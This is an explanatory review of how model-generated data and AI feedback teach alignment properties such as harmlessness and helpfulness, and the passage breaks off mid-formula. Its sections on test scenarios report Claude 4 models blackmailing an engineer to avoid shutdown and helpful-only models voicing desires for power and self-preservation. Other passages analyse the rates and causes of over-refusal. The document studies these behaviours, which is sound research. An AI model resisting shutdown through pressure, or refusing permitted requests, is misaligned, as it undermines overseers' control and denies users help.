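# Which alignment properties can be taught with model-generated data and which cannot

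## What is model-generated training data, and when has it taught a property?

Model-generated training data is text that a language model writes or labels and that developers use to train a language model, sometimes the same one. It can be a question, an answer, a criticism of an answer, an article or story, or a judgment about which of two answers is better. In the early years of chat assistants, people supplied nearly all training data of these kinds because models were too unreliable at writing and judging it. In the 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert dates the shift to model-generated data to about 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and says the leading models now need such data to perform at their best.

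Much model-generated training data teaches skills such as mathematics or programming, where a computer can often tell a right answer from a wrong one. Alignment properties concern conduct: whether a model refuses to help with serious harm, is useful to the person asking, is honest, and keeps its values in situations its developers never thought of. Running a program can't settle whether a refusal was warranted, so a person or a model has to judge, and people and models make different mistakes.

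### Where generated data enters

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to do so by training it to imitate demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts. Next, in preference training, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, a judge records which is better, and further training makes answers like the better one more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the preference labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a newer stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

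Developers can use generated data at each of these points. After pretraining, they can train the model on generated articles and stories, such as stories about AI systems that behave well (synthetic document training). For supervised fine-tuning, a model can expand a handful of seed prompts into thousands, answer them, criticise and rewrite the answers, and filter out the bad ones. Lambert regards the choice between human and model-written answers as largely settled in favour of models, since strong models now write better answers than most people can produce at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The datasets have grown from around 10 million tokens (word fragments) in Alpaca, a well-known 2023 set with 52,000 prompts, to on the order of 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, from 2025. It is less clear whether models can replace people in labelling preferences. Academic experiments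 find AI labels about as good as human ones, yet the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and explanations for this are mostly guesswork.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at Anthropic for producing conversations in which a user asks for advice on a hard ethical problem. Claude, Anthropic's model, does nearly all the writing. The pipeline splits Claude's constitution, a document that states how the model should behave, into sections and then generates scenarios. Claude drafts a user's message for each scenario and revises it. Claude then answers the message under an extra instruction to follow the constitution, and finally rewrites the answer with the relevant section in view. Claude is the teacher, and the model that trains on the finished conversations is the student.

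### How a label becomes behaviour

A preference label is a thin record. It states that answer a beat answer b, and Lambert points out that the winner need not be a good answer, since both may be wrong. To learn from such records, developers usually train a reward model, a language model altered to put out a single number, r, for any answer to a prompt. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

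P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The chat model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original chat model.

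Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It uses a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the chat model from before this training. For each pair, training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model's probabilities. In effect, an answer's score is the change in its probability. Because only the gap between the two answers counts, Lambert notes that the probability of the chosen answer can even fall, as long as that of the rejected answer falls further.

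Neither method uses information about who made the label. Training fits any consistent pattern in the labels, including unwanted ones. If the labels favour long answers, training rewards length. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of human and AI labels, found that answers got longer with both. Picking the highest-scoring of sixteen answers raised the average length from 278 characters to 570.

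### Noise and bias in labels

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise means random errors, so different raters mislabel different pairs, and bias means errors that go in the same direction each time.

If human raters each pick the better answer 75% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, a majority of five 90%, and a majority of nine about 95%. An AI judge that is right on 85% of pairs is more accurate than any one of these raters, but if it is wrong on the same 15% every time, asking it repeatedly leaves its accuracy at 85%. A reward model averages out random mistakes in a similar way, even when each pair has only one label, because they push its scores in no consistent direction. It does learn from mistakes that all push its scores in the same direction.

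Dubois and colleagues estimated both noise and bias. They measured noise by how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others, which was about 35% of the time for crowdworkers and 10% for GPT-4. They measured bias by comparing the majority of four AI labels with the majority of four human labels, and the two differed on about 33% of pairs for one of their best GPT-4 prompts. A single label from a pool of simulated AI raters matched the human majority 65% of the time, compared with 66% for an additional person, and the human advantage appears only when several labels are combined. Human bias is zero by definition here because the human majority is the reference, so this measurement cannot detect mistakes that most people share.

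Noise in the labels can also do harm. When Dubois and colleagues trained a model against a reward model built on human labels, its answers improved and then got worse as its reward score rose. This decline did not occur with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, and the researchers suspect that the variability of human labels is part of the reason.

Polling several different models reduces bias less than one might hope, because models often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges, where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. In this study φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent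 ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker effect, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, but the dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

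Human labels are not independent either. Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which is probably too high because the human majority again served as the reference answer. With five independent votes, the 95% in the example would fall to about 90%. One likely cause of the dependence is that raters share working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that errors from this source may be correlated across raters, in which case the usual check for agreement between raters will not remove them.

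Raters also share tastes. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always picking the longer answer matches about 57% of the human labels in two public collections, compared with 50% by chance. The evidence that human labels cause flattery is more mixed, though researchers often blame them for it. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the answers people prefer are somewhat more validating on average, but the largest margins often occur where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

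So Lambert's rule is probably best read as a matter of degree. AI judges share several of these human tastes and exaggerate some of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the judges it tested favoured vague and flattering answers more strongly than people did. AI judges also show self-preference bias, a tendency to rate their own answers higher than the quality warrants.

Developers accept this largely because AI labels are cheap. According to Lambert, one human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than $0.01. Labelling 10,000 pairs once therefore costs at least $10,000 with people and under $100 with a model. Buying nine human votes per pair, as in the example, would cost at least $90,000. Many teams new to preference training don't use human labels at all.

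### What people still supply

A pipeline in which no person labels an answer still depends on human decisions, because people write the principles. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models on the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Claude uses the constitution to produce documents, conversations, answers and rankings of answers for training. Anthropic's older method, Constitutional AI, already used written principles this way.

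People usually also write, or at least choose, the seed prompts, which determine the situations the training covers. Lambert counts prompt writing among the main remaining uses of human data. Developers also decide how much human text to keep in the training data. Keeping human text is one safeguard against model collapse, in which successive generations of models trained on model output lose rare content and later quality.

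The choice of teacher is easy to overlook. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for their advice conversations rather than Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to harmful acts when working autonomously. They could make that choice only because someone had already tested both models for this fault. The last human contribution is the final evaluation. An AI judge can score cheaply, but according to Lambert, people still have to create the benchmarks and their ground truth.

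### When a property counts as taught

Training can improve a model's test results without teaching it the property being tested. Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the Claude 4 models sometimes did. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained models on examples of good conduct in them. Misconduct fell on the original tests but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best, and the audits of the experimental models are better evidence.

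A property counts as taught if an external check shows that it holds in situations unlike the training data, and if the training used no human labels for that property. An external check is any test that does not rely on a model's opinion, such as a known fact, a program run or a human verdict. It is needed because an AI judge with the same blind spot as the teacher, the model that generated the data, will pass the student trained on it. Excluding human labels makes it possible to attribute the result to the generated data, though never entirely, because the teacher learned from human text and often from human labels at an earlier stage. Anthropic's audits used unfamiliar situations but were automated, so they meet the requirement for new situations better than the requirement for an external check.

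Success on these terms has four requirements. First, someone has to state what is wanted clearly enough for a model to apply it to cases they did not list. Second, the judge has to be able to recognise the desired property when it appears. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples by the score of their RLHF reward model than when they prompted a language model to look for the specific misconduct. They concluded that the reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in that setting.

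The data also have to cover enough situations. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its material on avoiding harm was chat without any examples of a model using software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved when using tools more because of this gap than because of anything bad the data taught them.

Finally, someone has to be able to check the result. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the AI judges are and which mistakes they share before relying on their votes. At Lambert's prices, having people label a few hundred such examples would cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

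## Can written principles replace human labels for harmlessness?

In this research, a harmless model neither hurts the person it is talking to nor helps anyone hurt others. Collecting human labels for harmlessness is unpleasant because people have to coax a model into producing vile or dangerous text and then rank the results. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced all of those labels with a model's judgments under short written principles. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. Later work at OpenAI and Anthropic kept the idea but changed the kind of text people write. The hardest cases are requests whose wording doesn't show whether an answer would do harm.

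### Rewriting harmful answers

Constitutional AI begins with a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained by RLHF on helpfulness labels alone, so it tends to do whatever a user asks. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which doesn't exist. The researchers then append an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and the model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. A second instruction is to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises strongly against the hack and warns of legal trouble.

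For training, the researchers drop the first answer and the critique and pair the user's question with the rewritten answer. This produces an ordinary demonstration, such as a request for help with hacking followed by a refusal and the reason for it.

At this stage, a principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the rewrite. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen and drew one at random for each of four rounds of revision. With 182,831 harmful prompts, this gave more than 700,000 rewritten answers. They fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on these and, to keep it useful, on the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary questions.

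The procedure can apply principles that don't fit the case. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model first gave shoplifting tips, and its first revision suggested food banks instead. In its second critique, the model described this answer as perfect. By the fourth round, it had cut the mention of illegality as possibly too intense for young children, although nothing in the question suggested a child. One of the sixteen principles concerns suitability for children, and the procedure draws principles at random.

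Bai and colleagues found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm, and that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. When they skipped the critique and asked only for a revision, small models did worse, but the largest did about as well as they had with it. So the critique's reasoning probably contributed little in large models, which could already write a harmless answer when told to.

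### Turning principles into preference labels

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time, so the first stage makes good refusals common enough to reinforce. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. An AI judge, in most runs a plain pretrained model, receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one of sixteen further principles. One principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

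The researchers take the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the next word and rescale them to add up to 1. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the label is 75% for A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% label trains the reward model towards a gap of about 1.1 points between the answers' scores, since sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75. With a 100% label, training keeps pushing the scores apart because the sigmoid never reaches 1. Graded labels gave much better results than all-or-nothing ones.

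This became a problem when Bai and colleagues let the judge reason in writing before choosing (chain of thought). The reasoning usually ended with a clear choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. As a crude remedy, they forced every label into the range from 40% to 60%, which limits the target gap to about 0.4 points. Without the limit, the chat model learned to give more extreme answers.

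A single reward model is then trained on the harm labels and human labels for helpfulness, and the remaining steps are the same as in RLHF.

### The evidence from 2022

Bai and colleagues first tested whether models could recognise the better of two answers, using 438 pairs that Anthropic researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models already scored well over 90% on 221 older pairs, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms, including cases where a harmless and useful answer should beat an evasive one. They compared the models with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, which the AI judge was meant to replace. Pretrained models using chain of thought did slightly worse than these reward models, but the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would catch up.

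Among the 52-billion-parameter models, those trained with AI labels were nevertheless more harmless than the one trained with human labels for harm, at any given level of helpfulness. To compare models, crowdworkers talked to two at once and picked the better answer at each step, making roughly 18,000 comparisons across 24 versions. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The model trained only on rewritten answers, the first stage of the method, was still more harmful than the one trained with human labels. Having the judge use chain of thought made the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

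The comparison somewhat favored the AI labels, though. Anthropic had collected its human labels earlier, when it asked workers only which answer was more or less harmful, and they often preferred evasive answers. The model trained on those labels refused to say what the best career path for a woman might be. For the new comparison, Anthropic told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and several of the AI judge's principles warned against preachy or over-reactive answers. The experiment therefore compares AI labels made under a good instruction with human labels made under a poor one. People given the newer instruction might have labelled just as well. The more certain advantage of written principles is that correcting them requires only editing a sentence, whereas correcting human labels means collecting them again.

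When trained for too long, the new model became harsh with users or added stock reassurances to its answers, such as telling someone who had asked whether white people are superior that they were "valued and worthy". A reward model only approximates what its designers want, and a model trained against it for long enough will learn to give answers that score well but that the designers don't want. Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, as did using many principles instead of one, but Bai and colleagues judged both changes by reading samples.

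### What stayed human

People still did a good deal of the work:

- Crowdworkers supplied all 135,296 preference labels for helpfulness, and the helpful-only model that wrote the critiques had itself learned from human labels.
- People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts in the first stage, about 23%, and all of the ordinary ones. A model wrote the rest, along with nearly a million extra prompts for reinforcement learning.
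- The researchers wrote the principles, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and said that a wider group of stakeholders should redo them. They also wrote sample critiques and sample judgments for the models to follow.
- Crowdworkers carried out the final evaluation.

The experiment meets two parts of the standard for calling a property taught, because no person labelled answers for harm during training and people did the final evaluation. Its evidence on new situations is weaker, because the test conversations, though new, were similar in kind to those in the training data.

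### One broad principle or many narrow ones

Anthropic's researchers next asked whether a single principle could replace the sixteen. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examined faults that human labels had missed. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, a helpful-only model listed secrecy, force and deception. The researchers chose five such traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and wrote four principles against each. They then trained one reward model on AI labels made under those principles and another on labels made under instructions that amounted to "do what's best for humanity".

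Both reward models had to choose between a risky and a harmless reply to questions such as whether the model should shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. The single broad principle worked nearly as well as the targeted ones, even though it mentioned none of the traits. Its reward model was also better at detecting ordinary harm than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers rated a chat model trained with this reward model almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with the usual list of principles, and it was much less inclined to express a wish for power. This worked only with large models, and the ability appeared rather suddenly as size increased.

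Kundu and colleagues stress that these tests measured what a model says about itself. A model can act differently from how it describes itself, as the Claude 4 models did when they resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios.

Specific principles gave finer control over particular harms, and they leave less for the judge model to interpret. The judge has to decide for itself what "best for humanity" means, so a short constitution leaves contested moral questions to a model that nobody can fully inspect instead of addressing them in a text that anyone can read. Kundu and colleagues regard this as a significant drawback.

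### Breaking the policy into yes-or-no questions

OpenAI used more detailed principles. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) objected that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. A company running a chatbot, they argued, needs to specify which requests to refuse and in what tone. Human labellers without precise rules have the same difficulty. Some of OpenAI's labellers favoured answers that sent suicidal users to a US hotline, which is no use to someone in another country.

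The method splits the policy into small propositions about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A grader, a language model prompted with the policy and examples, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then classify combinations of propositions as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. For a request that the model should refuse outright, a clear refusal with a brief apology ranks first, a scolding refusal ranks lower, and an answer containing the forbidden material ranks last.

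During reinforcement learning, the total reward is the ordinary helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of the grader's probabilities:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is one of about 20 features, mostly the probabilities of single propositions. To fit the weights w, the researchers have a model write four answers of known rank to each training prompt. For any two answers, the loss is max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)). It is zero if the better answer scores at least one point higher, and 0.6 if it scores only 0.4 higher. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in minutes. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

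The researchers compared the result with two other models of about GPT-4's size. One was trained without safety data, and the other was trained on answers labelled by annotators who had worked with similar policies for months. Members of the research team rated the models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Answers free of forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
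|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it gives wrongful refusals and harmful answers equal weight. Few people would accept that weighting when the harmful answer explains how to kill someone. On 790 prompts from real users that an automatic filter had marked as unsafe, OpenAI's own grader found forbidden content in about 4% of the rule-trained model's answers and 0.2% of the human-labelled model's. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, found it in 4.8% and 1.2%. Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm would choose the human-labelled model. The F1 score also understates how much safety training achieved, because the untrained model scores 95.8 in the table even though about 31% of its answers to the same prompts contained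 forbidden content.

### Where over-refusal comes from

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have answered. A common test is XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Of the 198 relevant questions, the model trained on human labels refused 4.5%, while the model trained on rules and the one with no safety training each refused 0.5%.

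Mu and colleagues attribute their human-labelled model's excessive refusals to a gap in the training data rather than to overcautious labellers. Their first version refused every safe request in the test because only a third of the safe training prompts came with a refusal marked as a bad answer. The reward model had seen far more refusals that scored well than refusals that scored badly. The faulty data made up only 1% of its training set. The researchers repaired it by hand, inserting low-ranked refusals from a list of about fifty, and the 84.7% in the table was measured after this repair. A pipeline that generates AI preference labels could have the same gap. Rule-based rewards avoid it because the grader scores each new answer during training, so a wrongful refusal loses points whenever it occurs.

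Weak graders also cause over-refusal. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for one trained with about 0.5% as much compute. Chat models trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger graders, but they refused more harmless requests. They apparently learned to refuse because even a poor grader could reliably reward refusals.

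Deciding which requests to refuse is harder than checking whether an answer contains an apology. OpenAI had both automatic and human labels for the right type of response to its training prompts. The human labels matched 96% of the automatic labels for a gentle refusal (as in conversations about self-harm), 90% of those for a flat refusal, and only 85% of those for an answer. That last group includes the borderline requests, such as classifying a hateful text without adding to it. These figures are from 2024, and labels from current models would probably match human labels more often. But better models can't settle cases where two people applying the same policy would disagree.

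### Putting the rules into the model

In both Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards, the written text guides the judge, and the chat model has to infer the rules from the scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules to the chat model itself. It starts with a model that has been trained only to be helpful and that writes out a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the prompt and has the model reason about the policy and answer. A reward model, also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Their reasoning still refers to the rules, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce it. Reinforcement learning follows, with scores from the same reward model.

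In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how to handle payments for a porn site so that the police can't trace them. The model decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, recalls the policy on helping with crime and refuses. A model that had only learned which requests look dangerous might well have missed this one.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up deliberative alignment as constitutional AI plus chain of thought. The summary is fair as long as one remembers that Bai and colleagues had the judge reason in writing, while OpenAI trained the chat model to reason about the rules whenever it answers.

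People wrote the policy, but according to OpenAI, no one labelled any of the answers or reasoning in the training data. OpenAI also reports that the resulting o1 model was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time both at resisting attempts to trick it and at answering the harmless questions in XSTest. This supports the idea that a model can become less harmful while also refusing fewer harmless requests. It is weaker evidence that the training method caused the improvement, since o1 also differed from those models in general reasoning ability.

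### Explaining the reasons

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is over 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), while each of the company's 2022 principles was a sentence or two. Anthropic explains that its previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, and that it now thinks a model needs to know the reasons for a rule to handle unforeseen cases. Anthropic uses some of the data Claude generates from the new constitution to teach Claude the constitution itself, which brings its practice closer to deliberative alignment.

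Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant in *Claude's Constitution* that rules are more predictable than judgment, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. They keep absolute rules for a few extreme harms, including help with biological weapons. Elsewhere they prefer judgment, partly because they think a model can learn something broader from a narrow rule. For example, a model taught to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping them.

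The document also treats over-refusal as a failure. It lists more than a dozen forms, such as citing very unlikely harms, giving a watered-down answer without saying so, and calling a request harmful because of its superficial features. An AI judge could use such a list to mark down responses, much as OpenAI's method uses propositions. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on whether explaining values leads to fewer wrongful refusals than listing principles did.

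### Why harm suits the method, and where the fit ends

The wifi example shows why harmlessness was a good property to start with. The model that recommended VeryEasyHack could explain, one instruction later, what was wrong with doing so. It had the knowledge from its human training text, but training for helpfulness alone had not taught it to apply that knowledge. The model could recognise harm in a finished answer more easily than it could avoid harm while helping a user. When this is true, a judge no more capable than the student can still produce useful labels. It also helps that a rule such as "Don't help with break-ins" is easy to write down and, in most cases, easy to apply.

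Both advantages shrink when the harm depends on something outside the conversation. Askell and colleagues consider a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. The user might be a nurse or someone at risk of suicide, and the model can't check. They propose imagining that 1,000 different people sent the message and choosing the best reply to all of them. Claude should probably answer a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, because most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find. It should be more cautious about a request for step-by-step instructions for making such a gas.

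The exercise comes down to a rough inequality. Suppose a share p of the senders would use the answer to do harm of average size H, and each of the others would gain a benefit B. Answering does more harm than good when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If one sender in 1,000 is malicious, refusing everyone is the better policy only when the harm from helping that sender is more than 999 times the benefit of helping one of the others. The harm from a biological weapon easily exceeds that threshold, so the constitution has Claude refuse even someone who is probably a vaccine researcher. The harm from information about household chemicals doesn't, and answering adds even less harm because a malicious user could find the information elsewhere. An AI judge comparing two answers to one message has to guess the share of malicious senders, the harm and the benefit from general knowledge, and if the judge and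 the student are similar models, they are likely to make the same errors. Users can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, and a judge that sees one piece at a time will have no reason to mark down an answer that helps.

Even perfect estimates would not settle how to weigh harm to one stranger against a thousand people being denied a useful answer. In OpenAI's experiment, whether the model trained with rules is better than the one trained on human labels depends on that weighting. Mu and colleagues leave the decision out of their method and assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on a policy.

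## When does AI feedback match human feedback on helpfulness?

Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harm but not for helpfulness. Helpfulness is harder to put into a rule, because a good summary has little in common with a good diagnosis, and what counts as help depends on what the user already knows and wants. But researchers at Google found that AI labels trained a summariser and a chat assistant about as well as human labels did. How far that result extends seems to depend on the quality of the demonstrations the student was trained on, and on whether the text given to the judge contains all the information it needs.

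### Google's head-to-head test

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used AI labels and human labels to train the same small model, the smallest version of PaLM 2, Google's model family at the time. The AI judge was the largest version. As in Constitutional AI, the judge's probabilities for the two answers became the label. The researchers asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averaged the results, because even the large judge chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs. They then trained reward models on either these labels or the original human ones and used them for reinforcement learning.

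Human raters ranked the resulting answers to new prompts. The baseline is the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF is statistically significant. In a third task, harmless dialogue, raters found 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. That agrees with the Constitutional AI result, though the raters in this task judged only harm, so a model could have scored well with unhelpful answers.

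Some of the improvement on summaries came from length. Both trained models' summaries averaged about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve relating the length ratio of two summaries to which one raters preferred, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. This was 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF, so more than half of each method's lead over the baseline disappeared. In helpful dialogue the correction changed little, leaving both methods at 61%. On another public dataset, from Stanford, neither method clearly beat the baseline after correcting for length.

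Training on AI labels achieved this parity even though they often disagreed with the human ones. On held-out pairs, the reward model trained on AI labels for helpfulness picked the answer that people had preferred 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. One likely reason for the parity is that some of the disagreements were human mistakes, and not learning those doesn't make a model worse. For summaries, the judge itself matched the human label 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with an estimate that human labellers agree with one another 73–77% of the time, though the comparison slightly favours the judge because they had kept only pairs on which the human labeller was confident.

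The judge didn't have to be large either. When the smallest PaLM 2 did the labelling, raters still preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, although this judge matched human labels on only 62.7% of pairs. The researchers then left out the reward model and had the small judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the ten scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gave each one, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 awarded 7.5. Direct scoring raised the win rate on summaries to 74%. It also avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from answers that the student wrote before training and may judge later ones badly.

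In helpful dialogue, the direct judge was the same model as the student before training, and raters preferred the trained student to the untrained one 66% of the time. So a model can become more helpful by training on its own judgments, at least in one round.

Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A summariser trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, and the difference is not significant.

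### Better labels or better demonstrations?

The baseline summarization model in Google's test learned from summaries that people had posted on Reddit, which weren't very good. Raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the Reddit ones 79% of the time. Google didn't test the obvious alternative of having the strong model write summaries and training the student to imitate them, without any preference labels.

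*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested AI feedback on general instructions, using about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose answers came from GPT-3.5. The usual method was to fine-tune a model on such answers and then apply DPO with preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. For most of the base models tested, the DPO step raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning alone on answers written by GPT-4 matched or beat the two-step method for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

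The evaluation used an AI judge, a weaker check than Google's human raters. The training labels made little difference, even though using this judge should have favoured AI feedback, because the same model with the same prompt produced both the labels and the final verdicts.

The paper offers a toy model as an explanation. It ranks 100 possible answers by quality, with the teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference training compares the student's own answers, so it can move the student towards the best of them, but those answers are rarely as good as the teacher's. Imitation brings the student directly to the teacher's level. If the student sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile, preference training could make it better than the teacher.

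Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. People who write demonstrations at scale often produce mediocre ones but can still recognise a better answer, so human labels contain information that human demonstrations lack. The result mostly shows that when AI labels improve a model, they may be making up for poor demonstrations earlier in training. It doesn't support hiring people instead, since the winning method also used only model-generated data. A company training the strongest model in existence can't fix poor demonstrations by imitating a better model, because there isn't one. Google's direct-scoring result suggests that comparisons can still help in that case, as the judge was no stronger than the student.

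### Sending the hard comparisons to people

Google's pooled human and AI labels may have failed to help because nobody chose which comparisons people should label. In 2025, Miranda and colleagues proposed routing, which uses a predictor to decide which comparisons go to people and leaves the rest to a model. According to Lambert, the best balance on broad evaluations seems to come from having people label a set of challenging comparisons while a model labels most of the data.

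Hard pairs are difficult to identify before anyone has labelled them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to label every pair and trains a reward model on the result. It then ranks the pairs by the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o preferred minus its score for the other answer. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. A strongly negative difference means that the label contradicts the pattern, so the method reverses it. People label pairs from the range in between where GPT-4o is least reliable. The next reward model is trained on these human labels and the AI labels that seem safest, with the human labels repeated several times so that the AI labels don't outweigh them. The process then repeats.

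On Anthropic's public preference data, an iterative method that used human labels for a selected 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's agreement with held-out human labels from 74.7% to 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs gave only a marginal improvement. In a separate test, repeating the cycle without human labels left accuracy at about 75%.

Xu and colleagues also trained chat models on the finished labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model with a fine-tuned baseline. It preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's labels 49.2% of the time, which is no improvement, the one trained on human labels 55.7% of the time, and the one trained on routed labels 58.1% of the time. So AI labels alone don't always match human labels, even when they come from a more capable model than the one Google used. The routed model's lead over the human-labelled one is small, and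 the researchers attribute it to dropping noisy human labels.

A different predictor looks for disagreement between models. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, estimate the expected error of an AI label as

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

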